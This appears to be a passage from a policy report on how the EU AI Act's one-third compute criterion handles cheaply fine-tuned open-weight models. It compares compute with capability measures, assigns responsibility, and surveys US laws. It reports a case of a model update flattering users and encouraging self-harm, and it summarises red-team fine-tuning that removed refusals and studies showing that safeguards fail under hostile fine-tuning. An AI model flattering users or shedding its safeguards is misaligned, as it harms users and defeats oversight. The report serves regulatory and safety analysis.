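Part of the improvement also comes from the extra computation a model does when it answers. In the same AIME experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,504, so each answer took about twice as much computation. *LIMO* argues that a model also needs room to apply its knowledge in long solutions.

Longer answers do not explain the whole gain. One answer from the trained model takes as much computation as two from the original, but the original needed almost four attempts to match the trained model's single-attempt score. Even then, someone would have to pick out the correct answer. Training therefore roughly halved the computation needed for a given chance of success.

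The extra computation an upgraded model uses to answer questions can soon exceed the computation used for the upgrade. The s1 training run used at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. If its model writes 10,000 more tokens per answer than the original, each answer takes about 6.5 × 10^14 extra FLOP, and this extra computation exceeds that of the training run after about 38,000 answers. The one-third criterion covers only training. A modifier can therefore release a model that performs much better partly because it uses more computation on every question, but only the short training run that taught it to do so would count toward the criterion.

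## Does fine-tuning compute predict how much a model changes?

Fine-tuning compute predicts a model's improvement well only when the original model, the training data and the training method stay the same. It can explain over 99% of the variation in test results under those conditions, but almost none when they differ. In one experiment, researchers trained three copies of a model on the same questions, each using worked solutions from a different teacher model. The compute differed by no more than 12%, yet the copies scored 52.8%, 62.2% and 72.2% on AIME 2025.

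The Commission's one-third criterion uses compute to indicate a significant change. A study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, treats compute as one of several possible indicators and concludes that only experiments can show how well any of them works.

### Comparing capability profiles

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) examines when a modified model behaves differently enough from the original to count as a new one. The European Commission (2025) announced the study in October 2025 as part of a collection of six, and said this work had informed its guidelines. The study presents its authors' views, not the Commission's.

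The approach they favor compares the two models' capability profiles, which are sets of scores for a model's ability in several broad domains. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) chose four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, conceptualization and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Their method uses ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 test questions. A language model applies fixed rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands. The tested model's score in a domain is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. To measure each domain separately, the method leaves out questions that demand more of another ability than of the one being measured.

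OpenAI's o1 averaged 5.33 on this scale, the highest of the models tested. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting model for Tina, averaged 2.85, slightly more than a Llama model with 11 billion parameters (2.63). The scores depend on how often a model succeeds, so an upgrade can raise them even if it only makes existing abilities more reliable.

There are two simple ways to turn a pair of profiles into one number. The L1 distance adds up the changes in all domains, ignoring whether they are gains or losses. The L-infinity distance is the largest change in any one domain. In this invented example, one modifier improves only reasoning and another improves everything a little:

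| Domain | Original model | Reasoning upgrade | Broad upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Comprehension and expression | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Conceptualization and learning | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| L1 distance from the original | | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| L-infinity distance from the original | | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The two distances are equal for the reasoning upgrade because only one domain changed, but the choice between them still affects whether the upgrade counts as a new model. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at the distance produced by a half-level change in every domain. The upgrade would stay below the L1 limit of 2.0 but exceed the L-infinity limit of 0.5.

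Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it counts every domain and because successive changes add up. If one modifier raises reasoning by 0.7 and the next raises comprehension by 0.7, the L1 distance from the first model is 1.4, while the L-infinity distance is still 0.7. L1 could therefore reveal a large change made by several modifiers in small steps, as long as later steps didn't undo earlier ones. But measurement errors add up too. If each score is off by 0.1, an unmodified model could appear to have moved by 0.4.

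Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that capability profiles suit a regulator who cares about broad changes rather than improvement on a few specific tasks. That makes the method a doubtful fit for upgrades that improve mathematics and little else. They also don't count better prompts or different ways of sampling answers as changes to the model. The s1 project's trick of inserting "Wait" would probably not count, even though it raised the model's AIME score.

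### Comparing individual answers

Two models can have the same capability profile and still get different questions right. The alternative is to compare their answers one by one, and Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest doing this with a score called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced CAPA in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and used it to show that language models acting as judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves.

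CAPA compares two models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each question, the tester uses the probabilities that the models assign to the options to calculate how likely the models are to pick the same one. The tester averages this over all questions and subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach by chance. The tester then divides the result by its maximum possible value, so the score is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything lower.

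Suppose the original model gets 50% of four-option questions right and the upgraded model gets 70% right. Two unrelated models with these accuracies would give the same answer on 40% of questions (35% where both are right and 5% where both make the same mistake). If the original and upgraded models agree on 70%, CAPA is (70 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 0.5. Without the correction for chance, any two highly accurate models would look similar, because both would usually be right.

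A model compared with itself gets a CAPA score of 1 only if it is certain of every answer. If it gives the correct option a probability of 70% and each of the three others 10% on every question, it scores 0 against itself, the same as two unrelated models. A regulator using CAPA to test whether a model is new would therefore have to use the original model's score against itself as the baseline, or use a simpler version of CAPA that considers only the option each model chooses.

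Neither direct measure can replace the other. A modified model might answer every easy question as before but improve sharply at the next level of difficulty, which would change its profile a lot and its CAPA score very little. Pacchiardi and colleagues lean toward profiles because CAPA depends heavily on which questions the tester picks, and testing everything a general-purpose model can do would take too many questions to be practical. They set no threshold for either measure because they regard that as a policy decision and had no data on how many modified models each possible threshold would cover.

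### Indicators and the missing experiments

Testing every modified model takes effort, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, quantities that might predict the test results. They list the modification's cost, its compute, the amount and variety of its data, and the strength of the change, such as how many parameters the modifier altered and by how much. A regulator could use the absolute values or compare them with the original model's size or training cost.

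No proxy works the same way for every modification. Quantization, for example, shrinks a model by storing each parameter less precisely. It requires almost no training compute but probably makes the model worse. Pacchiardi and colleagues also stress that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so a limit that suits one kind of change may not suit the other.

They propose finding out experimentally, one modification method at a time:

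1. Choose the quantities that describe the method, such as compute or number of examples.
2. Design experiments that vary these quantities systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several original models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If one or more of the quantities predict this distance well, set a limit on them that matches the chosen limit on distance.

For example, they would quantize several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter and test each version. They suggest that regulators focus on the most common methods, including LoRA, distillation and quantization. In effect, the Commission took the fifth step without the first four, and its criterion applies the same fraction to every method.

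The studies below do not follow the full protocol, because they mostly measure scores on particular tests instead of capability profiles. But several systematically vary compute, data, teachers or original models, which is enough to show where compute works as a proxy for how much a model changes.

### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for improvements made after pretraining. It is the factor by which the original training compute would have had to increase to get the same improvement without the modification. A gain of 5 means that the modified model performs as well as an unmodified one trained with five times the compute.

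Fine-tuning at the EU threshold adds a third to the original compute, which multiplies the total by 1.33. If fine-tuning were only as efficient as pretraining, the compute-equivalent gain would also be 1.33. On the trend that Kaplan and colleagues measured for pretraining, a gain of that size lowers a model's prediction error by about 1.4 percent.

Davidson and colleagues found much larger gains from much less compute. They compared published results instead of running experiments. One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain on those tests was more than 20.

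| Modification | Fine-tuning compute as a share of the original's | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training a solution checker on feedback about each step | about 0.001% | about 8 on a mathematics test |
| WebGPT, which uses a web browser | about 0.01% | over 13 on a question-answering test |
| Toolformer | about 0.1% | over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates |
| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | about 0.3% | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests |
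| Small model trained on a larger model's explanations | about 2.5% | about 10 on a range of tests |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 10% | about 5 in science and technology, over 67 in mathematics |

In this table, the share of compute is a poor predictor of the gain. The last modification used about 10,000 times as large a share as the first, but its gain in science and technology was smaller. But across all the techniques they studied, including some that need no training, Davidson and colleagues found that larger gains tended to require more compute, either for fine-tuning or for running the model afterwards.

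The individual figures are rough. Many are lower limits, they come from different tests, and some include help from outside the model, such as Toolformer's calculator. The models are also several generations old. Even so, most of the gains exceeded 5, and the fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the original compute.

A more recent comparison gives a similar result. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions averaged 4.40 in the capability profiles by Burden and colleagues, compared with 3.73 for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used about 11 times as much compute on Llama as Qwen's developers used on the original Qwen model. This 11-fold difference is not a proper compute-equivalent gain, because the two models come from different families and Burden and colleagues did not score the Qwen model before its upgrade.

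### Where compute predicts well

The best evidence for compute comes from reinforcement learning runs that differ in little else. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how results improve as training continues. For a given model, dataset and method, the improvement followed an S-shaped curve:

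share of the eventual gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. With B at 2, close to what they measured for one of their best methods, a run achieves about 1 percent of the eventual gain at a tenth of M, 50 percent at M, 80 percent at twice M, and 99 percent at ten times M, after which even a tenfold increase in compute adds almost nothing.

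Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 chip-hours. They usually left out the first 1,500 chip-hours because including them made the fits less stable. Tina's training took about 8 hours on slower chips, so the fitted data usually start well above the compute used for the cheapest upgrades.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. As compute rose, each model's error rate on test problems fell along a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The formula for this relationship explained more than 99 percent of the variation for both Qwen and Llama models. A version fitted to the smaller Qwen models also predicted how efficiently the largest one would learn.

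But the formula has a separate starting level for each model size, and the test problems resembled those used in training. The models improved only marginally in two other subjects, coding and science, and the larger ones became worse at logic puzzles. Compute therefore predicted how much the models improved at what they practiced, which is much narrower than how their capabilities changed overall.

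### Same compute, different results

The experiment with three teachers comes from Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*. They collected 1.89 million questions and had three reasoning models answer each one until an automatic check accepted the answer. They then trained a copy of Qwen's 32-billion-parameter pretrained model on each set of answers:

| Teacher | Average answer length in training (tokens) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
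|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 3,757 | 84.3 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4,197 | 79.4 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,785 | 70.9 | 52.8 |

The sets of answers that produced the best and worst students differ in average length by less than 1 percent, so training on them took almost the same compute. Training on the longest answers took the most compute and produced the second-best student. Tian and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem, so luck in testing cannot explain a gap of 19 points. Part of the gap comes from extra compute at the time of use, because the best student's answers on AIME 2025 were about a third longer than the worst student's. The best teacher was also the team's own model, so an independent replication would be useful.

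The choice of questions also matters. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some compared 21 sources of mathematics questions, using 31,600 examples from each and DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. The model's average on three mathematics tests ranged from 38.6 to 58.8, depending on the source. Equal numbers of examples do not guarantee equal compute, since some questions lead to longer answers. More data did not reliably help either. The paper's final set of 1.2 million examples produced an average of 55.3 over 12 tests, compared with 42.1 for another public set of 1.4 million.

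In reinforcement learning, small technical choices can change the highest score a model can reach. Khatri and colleagues raised their estimate of this maximum from 0.52 to 0.61 by calculating the network's final layer with higher numerical precision. When they repeated a run three times, the estimate varied by only about 0.02. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower maximum scores, so which of two methods scores higher can depend on the amount of compute.

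Differences between original models are harder to isolate. Tan and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen models the same kind of training, after which the largest Llama model solved about 50% of the test problems and the largest Qwen model about 59%. These are final scores, so some of the gap may have existed before training. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model outperformed one with 8 billion parameters with only a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

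In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the role of pretraining more systematically. They pretrained small language models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. This let them vary the compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the better it did after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99.

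Models with more pretraining also improved faster. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added roughly the same number of points to a given model's score, and models pretrained on more chess games gained more points each time. The amount of pretraining data accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in this gain (a correlation of 0.84). Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a mathematics model with a billion parameters, although the pattern breaks down once a model can solve nearly all the test problems.

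If two models are the same size, a threshold set as a fraction of the original compute allows more fine-tuning compute for the one trained on more text. If the chess results carry over, that model also gains more from the same increase in compute, so the threshold would allow the most additional training where that training has the largest effect.

### Small runs with large effects, large runs with small ones

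A compute threshold can miss a small training run that greatly changes a model. Tian and colleagues used roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP for each training run, less than 0.1% of the compute used to pretrain the Qwen model. The best of the three resulting models scored 84.3% on AIME 2024. Qwen's own instruction-trained version of the same model had scored 26.7% in an earlier test by the s1 team.

The opposite error is to treat a model as new because its fine-tuning run was large, even though the run changed little. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe two modified versions of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and count their compute by the EU's method. Snowdon was trained in a small run meant to change the model's values, and Thomson in a much larger run meant to improve the model at professional work in law, tax and journalism.

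| | Original Qwen model | Snowdon (1.2 × 10^20 FLOP) | Thomson (1.6 × 10^23 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 71.7 | 71.7 | 74.6 |
| Political neutrality | 78.5 | 91.5 | 98.5 |
| Tax research | 68.0 | 68.0 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 87.5 | 88.0 | 86.7 |
| Coding | 39.8 | 35.6 | 37.4 |
| Total change over 23 tests, counting gains and losses alike | | 42 | 81 |

The last row applies the idea of the L1 distance to the individual test scores. Thomson took about 1,300 times as much compute as Snowdon, but its scores moved only about twice as far in total. Random variation probably accounts for part of both totals, and for a larger share of Snowdon's, since most of its scores moved by a point or less.

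Thomson's fine-tuning compute is almost five times the lower of the EU's two fallback thresholds (about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP), while Snowdon's is less than 0.5% of that threshold. Yet Thomson's average on general tests rose by only 0.6 points. Its developers designed the training to preserve the model's existing skills, so some of the compute went toward keeping the model the same.

Snowdon also shows a gap in capability profiles. A profile of the four domains covers abilities, so it would omit political neutrality, which is a tendency. The same team realigned the values of a much larger Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Its overall average rose only from 73.0 to 73.6, but its score for safety under adversarial testing fell from 95.9 to 78.8. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave this to later work.

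Such narrow changes can be important. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) documents a model that recommended urgent medical care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. A broad capability score could easily stay the same through such a change, however much compute the fine-tuning used.

### Would another proxy work better?

The other proxies that Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest have similar weaknesses. The amount of data is unreliable, as the comparison between 1.2 and 1.4 million examples shows. Tan and colleagues found that reusing the same problems up to 25 times worked about as well as using new ones with the same total amount of training. In that experiment, compute predicted the results better than the number of different problems did.

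More varied data does not reliably increase the effect of fine-tuning. Guha and colleagues got better results from the best one or two sources of questions than from a mixture of 8 or 16. The number of changed parameters doesn't predict the effect either, since Morris and colleagues achieved large gains by training only 13. It is also hard to judge how well a teacher model will teach from its own test scores. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Qwen's developers, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower on the target tests.

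Combining compute with other information might predict how much a model changes better than any single number. The most useful additions would probably be the original model's performance on the kind of task the upgrade targets, the source of the questions and solutions, and the training method. Early results from a run would also help, since Khatri and colleagues and Tan and colleagues could both predict later results from them. But a modifier who collects early results is already testing the model directly, which a proxy is supposed to make unnecessary.

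Experiments to find such a combination would have to repeat each training run, because the outcome also depends on chance. Repeating runs need not take much compute. A full audit took only minutes to hours for the small fine-tuning recipes examined in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026).

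## Who is responsible when the modifier is below the threshold?

If an upgrade stays below the one-third criterion, responsibility under the AI Act's model rules depends mainly on whether the original model is in the systemic-risk class. If it is, the original provider probably has to allow for upgrades it could reasonably foresee. If it isn't, usually nobody has to check whether the upgraded model poses a systemic risk. Nobody has to document the upgrade in either case, because the original provider's documentation covers only its own work on the model and the modifier doesn't count as a provider.

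| Original model | Upgraded model | Who has to assess systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| In the systemic-risk class | Changed in a way the original provider could foresee | Probably the original provider |
| In the systemic-risk class | Changed in a way the original provider could not foresee | Unclear |
| Not in the class | Less capable than the most advanced models | Nobody |
| Not in the class | As capable as the most advanced models | The modifier, if the Commission treats them as the provider |

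### If the original model has systemic risk

The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's risks over its whole lifecycle. According to the European Commission, the lifecycle continues while the model is on the market and in use, but it includes only the provider's own changes, not an outsider's upgrade. The provider must still assess the risks of publishing the original model, including what other people can turn it into.

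The guidelines do not specify how much modification the original provider has to anticipate. The best clue is the Commission's justification for the one-third criterion, which is that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This suggests that smaller modifications are the original provider's responsibility. The Commission never says so, but the inference fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes reasonably foreseeable harm that can spread through the chain of companies building on a model.

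But compute is a poor guide to what a provider can foresee, since a small run may rely on a newer teacher model and a much larger one may follow a well-known recipe. If the Commission applied the inference literally, the original provider would also have to anticipate whatever a modifier could do before meeting the criterion. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, a modifier could spend about $21 million on H100 time before reaching that point, assuming $3 per chip-hour and 50 percent utilisation.

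A small upgrade with an unforeseeable effect could therefore leave nobody responsible at first. The Commission could still decide that the model had changed significantly and treat the modifier as its provider. The original provider would also have to reconsider its assessment once it learned of the upgrade, because its duty continues after release.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how providers can meet these duties. Providers that sign this voluntary code can use it to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. Others have to demonstrate compliance some other way, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications to their models.

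No measure in the Code's safety and security chapter deals specifically with upgrades by outsiders, but several affect them:

| Stage | What signatories commit to |
|---|---|
| Testing | Use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, to bring out what the model can do, and at least match the skills of people who might misuse it |
| Release decision | Leave a safety margin for tests that miss abilities and for capability gains after the assessment |
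| Safeguards | Make them robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the provider plans to release the model |
| After release | Monitor the model, for example by watching software repositories and public forums, and help modifiers report serious incidents |
| New evidence | Update the risk report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example through further training |
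| Unacceptable risk | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary |

The testing commitment is probably the most important one for open-weight models. If a provider's own risk scenarios include a skilled group that downloads the weights, the provider has to test what such a group could achieve. However, the Code gives fine-tuning only as an example, so a provider could argue that other methods bring out just as much capability.

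It is less clear what happens when someone publishes a successful upgrade after release. The commitment to update the risk report mentions further training without specifying who does it. A provider might argue that the upgrade changed someone else's copy, not its own model. But Samwald and colleagues also require an update when new developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. This requirement is harder to avoid, because a cheap upgrade with a large effect is evidence that the provider's tests missed something.

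Once a model's weights are public, the provider can do little about problems it discovers later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

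Safeguards inside the model don't solve this problem either. Casper and colleagues report that, in tests by independent researchers, the most resistant safeguards withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Training an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests therefore seems a very difficult way to meet the Code's standard for safeguards. A provider has a better chance if it can show that the model would not be too dangerous even without them.

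Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data can help with this, because fine-tuning cannot bring out knowledge the model never had. But a modifier can teach the model the missing material or let it search for the information. For providers of open-weight models, the Code therefore has most of its practical effect when they decide whether to publish the weights. The Code lists delaying publication as a possible safeguard.

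### How developers test for modification

A provider can test what modifiers could do with its model by modifying it first. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company accepts that testing an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify it.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the tests. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Playing this attacker, they fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models in two ways:

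1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities remained intact.
2. They used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, two fields where misuse could cause severe harm. They gave it suitable tools and used OpenAI's own training methods.

They then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models and with o3, a proprietary OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its internal threshold for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall, although the two were about level in a set of biology tests run with SecureBio, an outside organization. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. An internal advisory group at OpenAI reviewed the work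 and concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in either field, even after fine-tuning. The findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The study suggests that a $9 or $450 upgrade of gpt-oss was unlikely to cross OpenAI's threshold in these two fields at the time, because the researchers had at least 2,000 times the $450 budget and probably more skill than most modifiers. It is weaker evidence about reasoning upgrades in general, because gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning, so Wallace and colleagues did not expect dramatic changes in its general capabilities. The Qwen model behind s1 and Sky-T1 did not specialize in long reasoning, so it had much more room to improve.

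The comparison with other open-weight models is also flawed, as the researchers acknowledge, because they did not give those models the same hostile fine-tuning. It therefore underestimates what the other models could do and makes gpt-oss look as if it added more to the existing risk than it probably did.

A bigger limitation is that the test dates from 2025, while the weights remain available. Later modifiers can train the same weights with better methods and stronger teacher models. A pre-release test would have to be repeated to account for these improvements, and a bad result would then come too late to prevent publication.

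Few developers seem to have done even one such test. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Their survey covers mainly models from 2025, and developers may run tests they do not publish.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose making this kind of testing standard, with worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Developers would assess what a well-resourced modifier could get out of the weights, instead of how the model behaves as published. They would publish the weights without restrictions only if the remaining risk was acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions. Otherwise they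 would restrict, stage or suspend the release.

Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings before Z.AI widened access, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still hold the model back.

The framework is voluntary and offers a procedure rather than new measurements of what modifiers can achieve. It applies only to models that approach or match the most advanced ones in risk-relevant capabilities, but many cheap upgrades start from weaker models.

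### If the original model is not in the systemic-risk class

The provider of a model outside the class has no duty to assess systemic risk, so it does not have to consider what modifiers might do. An upgraded version can still enter the class in two ways.

The first is through its actual capabilities. Under Article 51(1)(a) of the Act, a model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can therefore qualify, and the required level of capability rises as the best models improve. The Act allows the European Commission to specify benchmarks and other indicators for measuring this, but the guidelines do not name any.

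A model enters the class as soon as it has these capabilities, without any decision by the Commission. But its provider might not have to report it. According to the guidelines, until the Commission sets further criteria, the duty to notify applies only when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP or when a modification to a model with high-impact capabilities meets the one-third criterion. An upgrade that used little compute to raise a less capable model to the top level would meet neither condition.

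The duties also apply only to providers, and a modifier below the criterion normally isn't one, so it is unclear who would have them. The Commission could probably solve this by relying on its underlying test, because the one-third figure is only indicative and an upgrade that brought an ordinary model up to the level of the most advanced ones would be a significant change in capabilities. The modifier might not learn of these duties until the AI Office contacted it.

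The second way is designation. Even if a model does not have high-impact capabilities itself, the Commission can put it in the class because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the enforcement of the Act. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
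- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model can handle
- its capabilities, including how well it can learn new tasks
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

These criteria are much broader than the one-third criterion and could cover a cheap upgrade with a large effect. User numbers are less helpful for open-weight models, because someone who downloads a model and runs it privately doesn't have to register with anyone. A designated provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

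The Commission could also designate the original model, perhaps partly because it is so easy to adapt. The original provider would then have to assess systemic risk, presumably including the risk from foreseeable upgrades, but the model's weights would already be public.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how this gap could matter for a strong model. Its reported training time implies about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming 50 percent utilisation and the H100's peak speed. That is half the amount that creates the presumption. If an outsider had turned it into R1 under the current rules, the work would have used too little compute to meet the one-third criterion. Whether the modified model belonged in the systemic-risk class would have depended on how it compared with the best models of January 2025, and neither DeepSeek nor the outsider would have had a clear duty to find out.

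### Who would notice?

The modifier is the first person who could notice that an upgrade has produced a very capable model. But most modifiers test what they set out to improve, such as mathematics, and have no duty to look for dangerous abilities. The original provider may not know that the upgrade exists.

Companies that build AI systems on a model can complain to the AI Office, but only about a provider's infringement of the Act. If the upgraded model has no provider, it is hard to see whose infringement they could allege. The scientific panel can send an alert about a model without alleging an infringement, but it first has to know which model to look at.

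Checking every model is not practical. Casper and colleagues point out that sites like Hugging Face already struggle to find models that break their content rules. Testing what each model could do after further fine-tuning would take far more computing. Researchers are developing ways to infer from a model's weights which model it was built from, and this could help an authority trace upgrades to the original. Neither checking nor tracing would reveal an upgrade that somebody keeps on their own computer.

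Independent researchers and ordinary users are therefore likely to notice first. Users spotted that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi, but Cursor is a well-known company with a product on sale. An anonymous modifier with a few hundred downloads would attract much less attention.

### Duties for modifiers or for original developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines how lawmakers could respond to risks from modified models. Its two main options are to impose duties directly on modifiers or to require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification. The paper was written before the Commission published the one-third criterion.

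Direct duties would apply to the person who causes the change and knows what it was meant to achieve. Modifiers might have to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. The strongest objection is that a rule broad enough to catch dangerous cheap upgrades would also catch an enormous number of harmless ones. Williams and colleagues stress that modifiers range from individuals to large corporations worldwide, and that many lack the information about the original model they would need to assess the modified one. A student who spent $9 on an upgrade cannot repeat a study like OpenAI's. Someone who intends harm may ignore the rule.

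Lawmakers could limit the duties to modifiers likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This would spare most hobbyists, but lawmakers would need a way to identify risky modifications without testing every modification.

Placing duties on original developers would regulate far fewer companies than placing them on modifiers, and those companies usually have more money and expertise. One test before release could also cover many possible upgrades. But developers cannot predict every modification, and they cannot recall released weights if a dangerous upgrade appears. A license can forbid certain modifications, but it has little effect on people who are willing to break it.

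A strict duty would therefore mainly affect whether developers publish the weights. Developers would often be safest keeping them private, which would also prevent useful modifications and independent research. Williams and colleagues warn of such overly restrictive behavior. They also point out that a regulator with power only over original developers might be unable to intervene directly when the developers' precautions fail.

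A third option is to rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can claim compensation for harm. This avoids new duties for harmless modifiers. The European Commission confirms that its guidelines do not apply to liability law, so staying below the one-third criterion does not protect a modifier from such claims. But compensation comes only after the harm, and a victim may be unable to identify the modifier or prove that the harm would not have happened without the upgrade. Williams and colleagues think this option may not be enough by itself.

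Williams and colleagues recommend combining the three approaches. Governments would issue guidance for everyone, include the risks of modification in any rules for original developers, and add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still increase the risk to an unacceptable level. The EU already has parts of this combination, since the Code calls for providers of the most capable models to consider fine-tuning attacks and some modifiers have duties of their own. The main difference is that the Commission's criterion for selecting those modifiers is the compute they used, whereas Williams and colleagues would select them by the risk they could add.

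## How do laws outside the EU treat modified models?

The main US laws on advanced AI models leave out almost everyone who modifies an open-weight model. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. None compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used for the original model, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

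The table applies these laws and three US measures that are not in force to three real modifications. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in 2025, and the Commerce Department rescinded an export rule from January 2025. The compute figures are estimates.

| | Tina ($9 version) | NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Cursor's Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
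| Original compute (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Added by the modifier | about 5 × 10^18 | at least 7 × 10^23 | about 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Total | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| EU one-third criterion | not met | not met | probably met |
| California, New York, Illinois | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| SB 1047 | not covered | not covered | not covered |
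| Executive Order 14110 | below threshold | below threshold | below threshold |
| 2025 export rule | not controlled | not controlled | not controlled |

NVIDIA and Cursor ended up with almost the same total compute. The two cases get different results under the EU's relative test, but the same result under a fixed limit on total compute.

### Whose compute counts?

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by training its own model in stages.

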